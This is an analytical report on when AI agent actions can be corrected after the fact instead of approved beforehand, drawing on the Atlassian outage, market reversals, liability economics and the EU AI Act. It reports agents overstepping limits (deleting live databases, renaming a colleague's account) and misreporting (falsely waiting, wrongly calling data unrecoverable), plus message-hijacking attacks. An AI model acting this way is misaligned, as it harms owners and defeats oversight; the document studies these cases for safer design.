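An agent that closes a browser tab can't assume that reopening it will bring the work back, because the saved state may be missing or out of date. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into test pages, closed the tabs and reopened them. Chromium and Firefox recovered unsaved text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three recovered unsaved text from an editor with formatting. When the page had saved only the first edit, Safari brought back that older draft. The tests used only two short drafts and a different method for Safari, so the results don't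 show that Safari itself is at fault.

An agent may lack the authority to undo its own action even when the record is complete. For example, a log may list exactly which access rights an agent removed from a colleague, but the agent can't restore them if only an administrator can grant access.

Atlassian, which makes workplace software such as Jira, had both the backups and the authority when it accidentally deleted 883 customer sites in April 2022. Its staff had meant to remove an old app from those sites, but someone supplied the sites' identification numbers instead of the app's. Colleagues had reviewed the script beforehand, but they checked how it made the deletions, not what the numbers referred to. The script deleted the sites in 23 minutes, and Atlassian didn't finish restoring them until April 18, nearly two weeks later.

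In its review of the outage, Atlassian (2022) explains that it regularly restored single customers but had no procedure for restoring hundreds at once. Its original method gave each site a new identification number, which staff then had to update throughout the connected systems. This would have taken three weeks. After four days, the engineers began developing a faster method that kept the old numbers, and they had to test it during the outage. Atlassian planned to require a tested rollback plan before anyone deletes customer data, and a waiting period before the deletion becomes permanent.

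A firm that changes its AI agents also needs to rehearse undoing those changes, because restoring the old instructions may not be enough. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing the whole recovery, including whether the older version of an agent can still use the memories and tools that a newer version changed.

Atlassian also could not restore whole databases without erasing work that other customers had done since the deletion. Each database held data from many customers, and more than 99% of Atlassian's customers were still working normally. Engineers therefore extracted each deleted site's data from the backups separately. This slowed the recovery, but Atlassian put the data loss at no more than the five minutes before each deletion.

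The effects outside Atlassian's systems were harder to repair. Some customers went up to 14 days without their software, including Opsgenie, which companies use to alert staff to emergencies. Restoring the sites recovered nearly all their data, but it could not deliver any alerts that customers had needed during the outage.

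## The conditions under which correction can replace approval

Exchanges and card networks can reverse a transaction without most of the trouble Atlassian had, because the transactions they reverse usually meet six conditions. An AI agent's owner can check for the same six conditions before letting the agent act without approval.

### Six conditions behind reversals

One condition is a complete record of each action. The record of a trade includes its price, its time and both parties, so an official can cancel that trade without cancelling others. The record of a card payment likewise includes the customer, the merchant and the amount.

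Correction also requires someone with authority over both parties. FINRA's *11893. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in OTC Equity Securities*, which covers shares not listed on any exchange, allows a FINRA officer to void a trade for both parties until trading starts the next day. Citibank had no such official, and it took almost 25 months to establish its right to get its money back.

Both sides need to know in advance what counts as an error. Otherwise, anyone who regrets a deal can call it a mistake. Stock exchanges publish the percentage by which a trade's price must differ from a reference price to count as an error, and card networks publish the reasons they accept for disputing a charge.

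Someone must have a motive to notice the error. A trader who has sold a $50 share for $19 will complain the same day, and most cardholders will object to a charge they don't recognize.

Correction can replace approval only if money can repair the loss. On an exchange it nearly always can, because each ordinary share in a company is as good as any other.

The reversal also has to come before other people rely on the result. For this reason, FINRA limits appeals against its own rulings. A party can normally appeal when an officer voids a trade in unlisted shares, but not if the officer finds that the error affected so many trades that the market needs a final ruling immediately. FINRA allows the same finding for listed shares when an error affects 20 or more securities within five minutes. Firms must know what they own before they can trade again, so FINRA accepts that an occasional wrong ruling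 will stand.

Some of these conditions have substitutes. UK banks have no authority over scammers, but victims still get refunds because the law requires the banks to pay. Noticing the error has no substitute, because a loss can't be refunded until someone finds it.

### Two AI actions compared

Suppose a firm's coding agent makes a mistake when changing how the firm's own program rounds invoice amounts. At another firm, an agent that screens job applications rejects a well-qualified applicant, who gets a standard letter and does not know that an AI made the decision.

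| Condition | Edit to the firm's own code | Rejected job application |
|---|---|---|
| Complete record | Yes, version control keeps the old code | Perhaps, but only the firm can see it |
| Authority over both sides | Yes, until outsiders use the program | Partly; the firm can reopen the application but cannot make the applicant come back |
| Agreed test of error | Partly; automatic tests cover what someone thought to test | No; good recruiters disagree about candidates |
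| Motive to notice | Strong if the program visibly fails, weak if it doesn't | Almost none |
| Loss that money can repair | Usually, since most of the cost is staff time | Only in part |
| Repair before others rely on it | Yes, if someone finds the error before release | Rarely; someone else soon has the job |

The coding error meets most of the conditions as long as the new code stays inside the firm. Nobody outside has to agree to a repair, and the developers want to find the bug because they will have to work with the program. Once the firm has used the program to send 3,000 wrong invoices, restoring the old code will not correct them. Shi and DiFranzo warn that version control may keep an excellent record of a change after its consequences have already occurred.

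Some bugs also stay hidden. If the agent's edit opens a security hole, the program keeps working as before, and the person with the strongest motive to look for the hole is an attacker, who won't report it. A firm that relies on correction therefore has to pay someone to look for such bugs, even in code it fully controls.

The rejected application meets almost none of the conditions, and better records would not help much. Shi and DiFranzo point out that an agent's operator can have a complete technical record while the person affected has not been notified, has no way to identify the action and has nowhere to ask for a correction. Of the 63 papers and documents they reviewed, 37 clearly described records of what agents did, and one clearly described a way for people to challenge an agent's action. They chose documents that describe systems in unusual detail, so a random selection would probably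 have looked worse.

The firm could tell applicants that an AI agent screened them, keep the job open for another week and have a person reconsider any rejection that an applicant challenges. This would give applicants a reason to complain while it could still help. But applicants cannot see the rival applications, so most could not tell a mistake from a fair decision, and many good candidates would not bother to ask. Someone who can see all the applications has to check the rejections before the firm fills the job. Shi and DiFranzo likewise recommend focusing human attention on steps that are hard to reverse or that affect people other than the agent's user, before those steps take effect.

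### Shavell on liability and regulation

Lawmakers face a similar choice when they deal with dangerous activities. They can make people pay for harm after they cause it, or set safety rules that people must follow beforehand. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that decide which works better:

- whether the government or the people who run the activity know more about its risks
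- whether those people could pay for all the harm they might do
- whether anyone would sue them
- what each system costs to run

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) models how firms take precautions when some victims don't sue and some firms can't pay for all the harm they cause. In the model, a firm spends money on precautions until another dollar would reduce its expected liability by less than a dollar. Suppose a firm with $200,000 in assets runs an agent that could cause a $1 million loss, and its victims would sue only one time in four. The firm expects to pay a quarter of $200,000 for each accident, or $50,000, so it takes the precautions that would suit a $50,000 accident, although the real loss is 20 times as large.

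Victims might not sue because the harm is hard to trace to its source, or because it falls in small amounts on many people. Both reasons apply to the rejected applicants, who don't know what happened to them and have each lost only a chance at a job.

Safety rules avoid this problem because a firm must follow them whether or not anyone would sue. But Shavell assumes that the regulator cannot see how risky each firm is and has to set one standard for all. The standard suits a firm of average risk, so safer firms take more care than is worthwhile and more dangerous ones take too little. Combining rules with liability is usually best. The regulator can then set a somewhat lower standard, and fear of liability makes the riskier firms exceed it. If firms have too little to lose for liability to influence them, rules alone do just as well.

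Liability is only loosely comparable to correcting AI agents, because it works mainly by making people careful in advance, whereas correction repairs the particular error. But both rely on a victim who notices, a cause that someone can trace and a party who can pay. Shavell's case for using both regulation and liability also fits what US exchanges did when they added price bands and kept cancellation for trades the bands miss.

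An extension of the model covers a danger that the regulator knows about and the firms do not. Firms that underestimate the danger take too little care even when they expect to pay for all the harm, and a rule can correct this. The maker of an AI model may be in a similar position to the regulator. It might learn from thousands of customers about a fault that each has seen once and would treat as bad luck, and it could block the faulty action for everyone.

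### Reversals between organizations

Authority to reverse an action is hardest to arrange when an agent acts on another organization's systems. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that the parties agree on it in advance. Two people could agree, before their agents trade, that an independent monitor will reverse the deal if it finds that one agent tricked the other into ignoring its safeguards. This would establish both the authority to reverse the deal and the test for error, which Quoine lacked when it reversed B2C2's trades.

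Whoever runs a channel where agents exchange messages could also withdraw a harmful message. An attacker can write a message that hijacks any agent that reads it and makes the agent forward the message. Deleting the copies would protect agents that have not read them yet, but it would not undo what the hijacked agents had already done.

Organizations may refuse to reverse an agent's actions. An online shop can plan for returns if 2% of its orders come back every week, but if agents cancel 2% one week and 20% the next, it no longer knows how much stock to buy. Someone also has to review the requests, and there may be many if attackers often hijack agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes that governments could intervene if the benefits are large enough, as the US did by giving credit card customers the right to dispute charges. Without a law or contract that requires reversal, an agent's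 owner has to assume that the other side will keep the money, the order or the data.

### What each method costs

Even when an action meets all six conditions, correcting it may cost more than approving it. The comparison depends on eight quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a | Cost of reviewing one action | $1 |
| p | Share of actions that are wrong | 0.5% |
| q | Share of wrong actions that reviewers catch | 80% |
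| H | Full harm from a wrong action that nobody stops or repairs in time | $400 |
| s | Share of wrong actions that someone repairs in time | 90% |
| R | Cost of one repair | $50 |
| h | Harm per hour until someone notices the error | $20 |
| T | Detection delay | 2 hours |

With pre-approval, the firm pays for every review and suffers the harm from the errors that reviewers miss. The cost per action is

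a + p(1 − q)H

With correction, the firm pays nothing for a good action. It repairs a share s of the bad ones, each of which costs R plus the harm done before anyone noticed, and suffers the full harm from the rest. The cost per action is

p[s(R + hT) + (1 − s)H]

In the example, approval costs $1.40 per action, with $1 for the review and $0.40 for missed errors. With correction, an error repaired in time costs $90, of which $40 is harm done before anyone notices and $50 is the repair. Nine in ten errors are repaired in time and the rest cost $400 each, so the average error costs $121. Since only one action in 200 is wrong, correction costs about $0.61 per action.

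Correction stays cheaper than approval as long as the firm repairs more than about 39% of its errors in time. A two-hour detection delay is not especially pessimistic, given that NYSE took 39 minutes to realize that some auctions had not happened and 83 minutes to learn that the problem went beyond the paused securities.

The 80% and the 90% matter more than the other figures. When a firm repairs a larger share of errors than its reviewers would have caught, raising H increases the cost of approval more than the cost of correction. When it repairs a smaller share, raising H increases the cost of correction more. If the firm could repair only half of its errors in time, correction would be cheaper only while H stayed below about $517, and if it could repair none, only while H stayed below $250.

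The rule compares average costs, so it treats a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $400,000 the same as a certain loss of $400. A firm with $200,000 in the bank could survive the $400 loss but not the $400,000 one. When an error could do that much harm, the firm should check whether it could survive the error before comparing average costs.

Reviewing every action can also be worse than having no control. When one action in 200 is wrong and does $400 of harm, a perfect reviewer prevents an average of $2 of harm per action. If each review costs $1, reviewers have to catch at least half of the errors to justify that cost. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If reviewers caught errors at that rate, approval would cost $2.73 per action, including the harm from missed errors, compared with $2.00 for letting the agent act and never repairing anything.

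Reviewers also tire, as those testers did, so q falls as they review more requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes a hypothetical reviewer who approves about 300 harmless requests and then a malicious one, which a reviewer with only five requests would have read carefully. A single fixed value for q overstates the benefit of requiring approval for every action, and is more accurate when only a few actions need approval.

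Nobody has good figures for s in AI agents. According to *Always-On Agents*, the widely used agent tests AppWorld and tau-bench check whether an action was correct but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong one. A firm that wants to use the rule has to measure its own s, for example by planting harmless errors and counting how many its staff find and repair in time.

The rule also leaves out the spread of errors into later work, as when a colleague uses an agent's wrong price in a quote. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this spread in a similar formula, in which each error does more harm as the share of unreviewed actions rises. The recommended share of actions to review is roughly a fifth if the expected harm from an unreviewed action is about a third of the cost of a review, 92% if the harm is 80% of that cost, and 100% if the harm exceeds it.

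The formula is a conceptual model, not an estimate from data, and it assumes that reviewers catch every error. But its illustrative figures imply that an error does about two and a half times as much harm when nobody reviews anything. If that were true of the firm in the example, correction would cost about $1.51 per action, more than approval. Correction therefore suits independent actions better than work in which each step builds on the one before.

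### Faults that repeat

An agent's errors often come in runs, rather than independently as in the example, because the same model with the same instructions tends to repeat a mistake whenever the same situation arises. Suppose a supplier changes its invoice layout and the agent starts reading the invoice number as the amount due. At 1,000 actions an hour and with a detection delay of two hours, the agent gets 2,000 actions wrong before anyone notices. At $90 each, the repairs cost $180,000.

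That figure somewhat overstates the harm from the latest errors, which have had less than two hours to do any, but it is far too low because it assumes that the firm can repair all 2,000 errors in time. If each repair takes an hour, ten people would need five weeks. Many of the correction windows would close before then, and each of the errors affected would cost $400 instead of $90. Atlassian ran into the same problem because it had a procedure for restoring one customer but not hundreds.

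Pre-approval handles repeated faults much better than isolated ones. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors will probably spot the first or second bad invoice and stop the agent. On average, a quarter of one error gets through first, at a cost of $100. In the example, correction saves about 80 cents per action, so it would take some 226,000 actions, or more than nine days of nonstop work, to cover the cost of one repeated fault.

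The firm can cap this loss by making the agent stop after every 200 actions until a person has checked a sample of them. The fault then spoils at most 200 actions, which cost $18,000 to repair. Checking ten of every 200 actions adds five cents to the cost of each action, so correction remains cheaper than approval if such a fault occurs less than once in about 24,000 actions, which is roughly a day's work for the agent.

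The agent reaches the cap of 200 actions in 12 minutes, so a ten-minute check would leave it idle almost half the time. The firm could let it keep working during the check, but a fault could then spoil about 370 actions, at a cost of around $33,000. The check may also miss a fault that affects only some actions. If one action in ten is wrong and the reviewer recognizes 80% of the errors, they will find none in a sample of ten 43% of the time. A cap on the total money the agent can move limits the loss even if the reviewer misses the fault.

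*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long chain. It recommends matching oversight to each action's risk and reversibility, for instance by reviewing actions in batches, and relaxing approval once an agent has proved reliable. An agent with a 0.5% error rate has only a 5% chance of completing 600 actions without an error, so 600 clean actions are fair evidence that its error rate is lower. Reviewing them at a minute each would take a person ten hours.

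But the agent completes those 600 actions in 36 minutes. A trial that short gives almost no evidence about a fault that begins only when a supplier redesigns its invoices. An agent whose good record has earned it more freedom still needs the cap, because that record covers only the situations the agent has already faced.

### Errors that nobody reports

Complaints are the easiest way to detect errors, but they reveal only some kinds. Suppose an agent decides 10,000 refunds and gets 50 wrong, 25 too low and 25 too high. Twenty of the underpaid customers complain, and none of the overpaid ones do. If the firm relies on complaints alone, it repairs those 20 errors and misses the other 30, including every overpayment.

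In the example, the agent makes errors 0.5% of the time, and the firm repairs only 40% of them. If the rest do their full harm, correction costs $1.38 per action, almost exactly as much as approval. But the firm's records include only the errors it repaired, so the error rate appears to be 0.2% and correction appears to cost 18 cents per action. A firm that judges its agent by complaints will be most confident in it when customers have the least reason to report errors.

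The firm can correct the estimate by checking a random 1% of refunds, whether or not anyone has complained. This costs a cent per refund. After 100,000 refunds, the firm would have reviewed 1,000 and found about four errors, giving it a rough but unbiased estimate of the error rate. The checks would leave most unreported errors uncorrected, because they miss 99% of refunds. They would also reveal repeated faults, which cause errors in almost any sample.

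An agent's own reports are a poor substitute for either. In Wang and colleagues' study of 95 failed runs, 72% contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the fault. The typical fault arose about a fifth of the way through a run, so there was usually time to stop it. The study covers only failed runs, so it excludes any in which an agent noticed a fault and recovered.

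Wang and colleagues also describe a run from outside those 95, in a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company's chat system as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to someone else and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. An owner who read those reports would have learned about the delay, but not that the agent had renamed an account without permission.

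Sometimes no agent writes the final report. In 26 of 58 failed runs from one public collection, a content filter at the model's provider stopped the lead agent, and the surrounding software issued a final answer anyway. Wang and colleagues found these cases with a simple text search, so the count doesn't depend on the AI model that made the study's other judgments. A person who checks only the final answer would not know that the work had stopped.

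Wang and colleagues found that a combination of controls would have addressed most of the errors in the 95 runs. These controls were independent judges that read the evidence the agents had ignored, task requirements fixed at the start, records of where stored facts came from, and fresh checks of the agents' beliefs against the outside world. A firm can do much of this by comparing the agent's report with bank, chat or database records, ideally using software or people that had no part in the work. Such checks may become harder with newer models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that allow monitors to catch a misbehaving agent are weakening.

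Other organizations can see errors that the agent's owner can't. If one firm's agent passes harmful instructions to another firm's agent, the first firm may never see the result. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes channels through which people and agents could report such incidents. However, agents could write convincing false reports in large numbers, and firms might not report incidents for fear of looking unsafe. Confidential reporting, as in aviation, might reduce that fear, but it would make it harder to hold anyone accountable.

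### Reversal under the EU's AI Act

The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, will soon require makers of high-risk AI systems to enable overseers, so far as is appropriate and proportionate, to "disregard, override or reverse" a system's output. Overseers must also be able to spot malfunctions, resist the tendency to rely too much on the system, and stop it safely.

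Reversing an AI agent's output does not always reverse its effects. An overseer can reverse the agent's rejection of a job applicant, but if someone else has started work in the meantime, the applicant still has no job. Article 14 does not require the firm to find the error while reversing the decision would still help, though the duty to watch for malfunctions makes the firm more likely to do so.

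The Act requires advance approval for one kind of system, which identifies people remotely from biological features such as the face. The user may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, border and asylum work where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A wrongly identified person may not know that a computer made the match, and a later correction cannot fully repair the harm of being stopped or turned away because of it.

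*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests that agents may need review after the fact, intervention while they act, and continuous monitoring. To keep intervention from slowing everything down, it proposes that software hold only the risky action and the steps that depend on it while the agent continues with the rest. Once a person has decided, the software would recheck the dependent steps against current conditions before running them.

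It also cites the legal scholar Fink's warning that the human overseer may become a "liability sponge", who takes the blame for failures that no overseer could realistically have prevented. This danger is greatest where the firm has weakened its other safeguards because a person is overseeing the AI. If a single employee nominally reviews 1,000 actions an hour and could not afford to pay for any of the errors, the arrangement combines the weaknesses of approval with those that Shavell found in liability.

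These duties have not started yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules for high-risk systems will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include screening job applications, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery and toys. The EU postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still drafting the rest, so firms do not yet have an official standard for how quickly or completely an overseer must be able to reverse an output.

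## Kinds of AI action that cannot be taken back

A firm that takes an irreversible action gives up the chance to decide later, when it may know more. When a firm compares the average costs of approval and correction, it overlooks this loss and treats an error that nobody can repair as just an expensive one.

### The value of waiting

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) applied this idea to activities that damage the environment. They showed that uncertainty about the damage can reduce an activity's net benefit, in which case an efficient policy would generally restrict the activity.

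*Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the reasoning with the example of a forest. The owner can predict what crops would earn on the land but does not know what the forest is worth, because it may contain valuable genetic information. If the owner keeps the forest this year, it can still be cleared next year, but once cleared it can't be recovered. Comparing only clearing the forest now with keeping it forever leaves out the option of waiting to learn more.

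Suppose an AI purchasing agent finds a batch of nonrefundable stock for sale. The firm has a 60% chance of gaining $100 on it and a 40% chance of losing $100. If the firm waits a day, it will learn which outcome to expect, but the delay costs $10 either way.

| Choice | Good batch (60%) | Bad batch (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy now, no refund | Gain $100 | Lose $100 | Gain $20 |
| Wait a day, then decide | Gain $90 | Lose $10 | Gain $50 |
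| Buy now, with a refund for a $15 fee | Gain $100 | Lose $15 | Gain $54 |

If the firm only compares buying with not buying, it buys, because it gains $20 on average. But waiting is worth $50, so buying now gives up $30. That $30 is the quasi-option value, the extra value of waiting over the better of the two immediate choices. The figures are averages, so they hold even for a firm that is indifferent to risk.

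If the seller takes back bad stock for a $15 fee, buying now is worth $54 and becomes the best choice. Each extra dollar on the fee lowers the value of buying now by 40 cents, so buying now and waiting are worth the same at $25, and above that the firm should wait.

The refund also has to be dependable. If the firm notices a bad batch only after the seller has stopped accepting returns, it loses the full $100. With a $15 fee, buying now is better than waiting only if the firm returns more than about 88% of bad batches in time.

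Waiting has no value if the firm learns nothing from it. The day's check would have to catch more than a quarter of the bad batches to be worth $10. If the reviewers were as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, waiting would be worth about $15, which is less than buying at once.

### What counts as irreversible

Fisher (2000), in *Reflections on Irreversibility*, recalls that other economists at first raised two contradictory objections to the idea. One was that everything is irreversible, because time doesn't run backward. The other was that nothing is, because enough money and technical skill can reverse any decision or replace whatever it destroyed.

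Fisher distinguishes losses that have good substitutes from those that don't. A power company that uses up one coal deposit can burn coal from another, but many people would accept no replacement for the Grand Canyon.

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) gives two reasons to care about irreversibility. The first is flexibility, which the firm pays to keep when it delays the stock purchase. The second is that some losses, such as the extinction of a species, differ in kind from anything money can buy, so compensation is inadequate for them. If an agent wastes $500 of a family's money, its maker can repay the $500, but no sum can replace the only recording of a dead parent's voice if the agent deletes it.

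Reversibility is also a matter of degree. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* bases it on how far an action's effects would fade if left alone and how far people could reverse them. The effects of a rude message to one colleague may fade within a week.

A payment is irreversible in practice once it is final and the recipient refuses to return the money. Other AI actions become irreversible in several ways.

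### Disclosing information

A sender can't take back information once someone has received it. Deleting a message removes one copy, but the reader may have saved, forwarded or remembered it.

The owner of leaked information can sometimes make the leak harmless. If an agent posts a password in a public forum, the owner can change it so that the leaked one no longer works. The owner can also replace card numbers and the keys that programs use to identify themselves, but not a medical diagnosis or the name of an anonymous witness. Some secrets matter only until a certain date, such as a price cut planned for Friday.

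Leaks are also hard to notice because copying a database, unlike deleting it, doesn't stop an application from working. An owner who learns that a key was public for two hours usually can't prove that nobody used it, and has to check everything the key gave access to.

Agents already handle this kind of information. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) grouped actions by customers' agents and had its model Claude rate their risk from 1 to 10. One group, which retrieved patients' medical records for users who requested them, averaged 4.4. Another, which stole access keys under the guise of ordinary software development, averaged 6.0. Anthropic believes that many of these thefts were security tests, so they are weak evidence of real leaks.

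### Destroying the only copy

Deleting a file is harmless if another copy exists, but otherwise the loss is permanent. Whoever deletes it often doesn't know whether there is another copy, because it may be somewhere they can't see.

On April 24, 2026, an AI agent working in PocketOS's staging environment, a practice version of the system, deleted the company's live database, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms linked to AI. PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, kept its data with the hosting company Railway. The agent was running in the coding tool Cursor on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that, according to PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, a single command also deleted the backups. The outage lasted 30 hours.

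*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Abdelwahab, describes how an agent deleted the storage volume that held the live data, though nobody had told it to delete a database. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found an access token on the user's computer and used it to delete the volume. The token gave access to everything in the account, far more than the work required. A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used Railway's programming interface, which deleted the volume immediately and offered no undo.

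According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), Railway first indicated that it could recover neither the database nor the backups. On April 27, Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab confirms that the customer got all of it back, and explains that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Railway also keeps copies at another site in case a data center fails, even for customers who set up no backups. Abdelwahab does not say which copies Railway used.

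PocketOS could not reverse this deletion itself, but Railway could. Other customers did not get their data back. In July 2026, denseflux (2026) described one such case in *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*. denseflux had asked an agent to install a new program next to a live application. The agent created a database for the program but entered the live database's address in the program's settings, and the program overwrote the live data. denseflux was on a cheap plan without backups. Railway's automated support account replied that the company does not restore data after a user's own actions, including actions an agent takes on the user's behalf. denseflux faced many hours, if not days, of typing the data in again.

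Another customer, docrocket-mad, accidentally erased a live database for a children's science business (*accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, 2026). When told that Railway could do nothing without backups, docrocket-mad cited the PocketOS recovery and asked for an engineer to look at the case.

The difference may be partly technical. The agent at PocketOS deleted a whole storage volume, whereas the other two customers lost data inside a volume that kept running, so later copies might also contain the damage. PocketOS's loss had also drawn a lot of attention online. A firm that relies on correction should plan around what its provider has promised, because the provider may not repeat what it did for another customer.

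The opposite mistake is to believe that data is gone when it isn't. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was testing Replit's coding agent. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes. The agent then wrote that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin later posted that Replit "was wrong, and the rollback did work" (LatestLY, 2025).

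Replit's instructions, as quoted by The Stack (2025), promised that a rollback covers database changes, which could have settled whether the deleted data was recoverable. Replit did not yet automatically separate the live database from the development one, so an agent working on development could delete live data. This is presumably also why the rollback restored it.

The agent's false statement that the data could not be recovered could have made the loss permanent. If Lemkin had believed it and started again from an empty database, the saved version might have expired before anyone looked for it. Lemkin told Fortune that, if he had known better, the right response would have been to challenge the agent's claim. An agent's report that an action is irreversible should be checked as carefully as its report that a task succeeded.

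### Physical and bodily effects

Restoring a saved version can undo a change to a file, but a bridge or a hand has no saved version to restore. Gray's "real" actions, such as moving an airplane wing, also change physical things that cannot be restored this way.

Removing the cause of a physical change doesn't always remove the effect. Fisher's example is a dam that its builders come to regret. Removing the dam doesn't restore the old valley. When the reservoir drains, its waterlogged banks can slide, and years of sediment may cover the valley floor.

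Compensation works least well when a person is injured. Money can pay for treatment and lost wages, but few people would agree to lose an eye for the amount a court would award.

Anthropic found a group of agent actions that moved containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals around laboratories. Sodium reacts violently with water. A robot arm that puts a container on the wrong shelf can move it to the right one, but can't undo dropping it into a wet sink. Anthropic could not tell whether these actions took place in real laboratories or in simulations. The actions show that people build agents for such work, but not that anyone has been hurt.

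A change to a database can also affect someone's body. Suppose an agent changes a patient's dose from 5 milligrams to 50. For two hours, anyone can fully undo the mistake by restoring the correct figure. Then a nurse reads the record and gives the dose. After that, restoring the figure can no longer prevent the overdose, although the software would still accept the undo for weeks.

### Promises and advice

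When an AI agent tells someone something false, the firm can send a correction, but the correction can't undo what that person did in the meantime. Suppose a landlord's AI agent tells a tenant that they can leave without notice, and the tenant signs a lease elsewhere the same evening. The landlord corrects the mistake by email the next morning, which is prompt by most standards, but the tenant now owes rent on two apartments.

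The firm can often remedy a mistaken promise by making it true, which it can't do with other irreversible actions. The landlord can waive the notice period, and the tenant loses nothing. A shop whose agent offers an unauthorized 30% discount can honor it. The firm pays for its agent's mistake, but the amount is limited.

A firm can't always make an AI agent's false statement true. If the agent gives a customer the wrong deadline for a tax return, the firm can't move the deadline and can only offer to pay the penalty.

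After the data loss in the denseflux case, Railway's automated support account advised denseflux to turn on backups and insisted that the cheap plan included them. denseflux sent a screenshot that contradicted this, and the account apologized and withdrew the advice. It had done little damage because denseflux had already lost the data and checked the claim. A customer who got the same advice before a loss and didn't check it would have believed that a backup existed when none did.

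### Losing the means of correction

Some actions do little harm themselves but destroy what people need to repair other mistakes. Examples include deleting backups, erasing logs that record old values, and removing the only administrator's access to an account. An agent that deletes a month of logs may make every earlier mistake from that month permanent, including mistakes by other agents and by people.

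The PocketOS agent's command hid the backups along with the data. Railway has since delayed the deletion of backups as well, and every deletion through its API now waits 48 hours.

Losing the ability to undo an action does more harm when nobody notices. In the stock example, the right to a refund makes buying now worth $54. If the seller ends refunds and the firm knows it, the firm goes back to waiting a day, which is worth $50, so it loses only $4 per decision. If the firm doesn't know, it keeps buying at once, and each purchase is worth $20, a loss of $34. A broken backup that nobody has tested causes the same kind of harm, because the firm keeps letting its agents take risks that only made sense with a working backup.

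Publishing an AI model's weights also removes a means of correction. The weights are the numbers a company sets when it trains a model, and anyone who has them can run the model. As long as the company runs the model only on its own computers, it can repair a dangerous fault or switch the model off. Once the weights are public, other people can keep using the faulty version whatever the company does. An agent with access to the stored weights could publish them with a single command.

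Companies also publish weights on purpose, and may have good reasons. As Fisher points out, an irreversible decision can still be worth making. Irreversibility is a drawback to weigh with the others, but the benefits can still be greater.

### Small steps that add up

A series of actions can be irreversible even though each one is easy to undo. Suppose an AI purchasing agent finds slightly cheaper parts each week and moves a few more orders away from a small local supplier. The firm could move any of those orders back the next day. After a year the supplier has lost most of its income and closes, so the orders can no longer be moved back, even though no single purchase was a mistake that a reviewer could have caught.

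Climate change is a well-documented case of the same pattern. One car trip makes no measurable difference, but some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so the buildup lasts long after people stop emitting them.

Information can accumulate in the same way. An agent might reveal a customer's town in one reply, their employer in another and their age in a third, to people who share what they learn. Each reply is harmless on its own, but together they may identify the customer.

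A series of actions can also continue for longer than the period in which they can be undone. If backups go back 30 days and an agent introduces small errors into a customer list every day for two months, the oldest version the owner can restore already contains half of the errors.

### How common such actions are

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy gives the best available estimate of how often AI agents take irreversible actions. In a random sample of 998,481 actions that customers' agents took through Anthropic's API, Claude classified 0.8% as apparently irreversible. It classified 80% as coming from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval.

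The 0.8% figure counts irreversible actions whether or not they are harmful. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer, which nobody can recall but which does no harm if it only confirms an appointment. The PocketOS deletion turned out to be reversible, but it still left car rental businesses without a working system for 30 hours. A firm therefore has to ask separately whether it can undo an action and how bad the result would be. Under the narrower definition, which considers only important consequences, the irreversible share would be well below 0.8%.

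Other features of the study push the figure the other way, or make it uncertain:

- Claude judged each action alone, so it could not count small steps that become irreversible together.
- Nearly half of the actions came from software engineering, where version control makes most work easy to restore.
- The sample counts actions, so an agent that edits files hundreds of times weighs far more than one that sends a single contract.
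- Anthropic's privacy rules prevented its researchers from reading the underlying conversations to check Claude's judgments.

The data also come from late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic expected riskier uses to become more common as agents spread to other industries, so the share may well have risen since.

Even if the figure is right, a small share of actions can cause most of the harm. With 0.8% of actions irreversible, there are 124 reversible actions for each irreversible one. If both kinds go wrong equally often, the irreversible ones do more total harm when an average irreversible mistake costs more than 124 times as much as an average reversible mistake. If a reversible mistake costs $90, as in the earlier cost rule example, the threshold is $11,160. A leaked customer database could easily cost more than that, while a wrong appointment email costs far less.

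If 0.8% of its actions are irreversible, an agent that takes 1,000 actions an hour takes eight irreversible ones every hour. A few leaks a day would barely change the agent's error rate but could greatly increase the total harm it does. The average error rate is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent is safe to leave unsupervised.

### When delay is irreversible too

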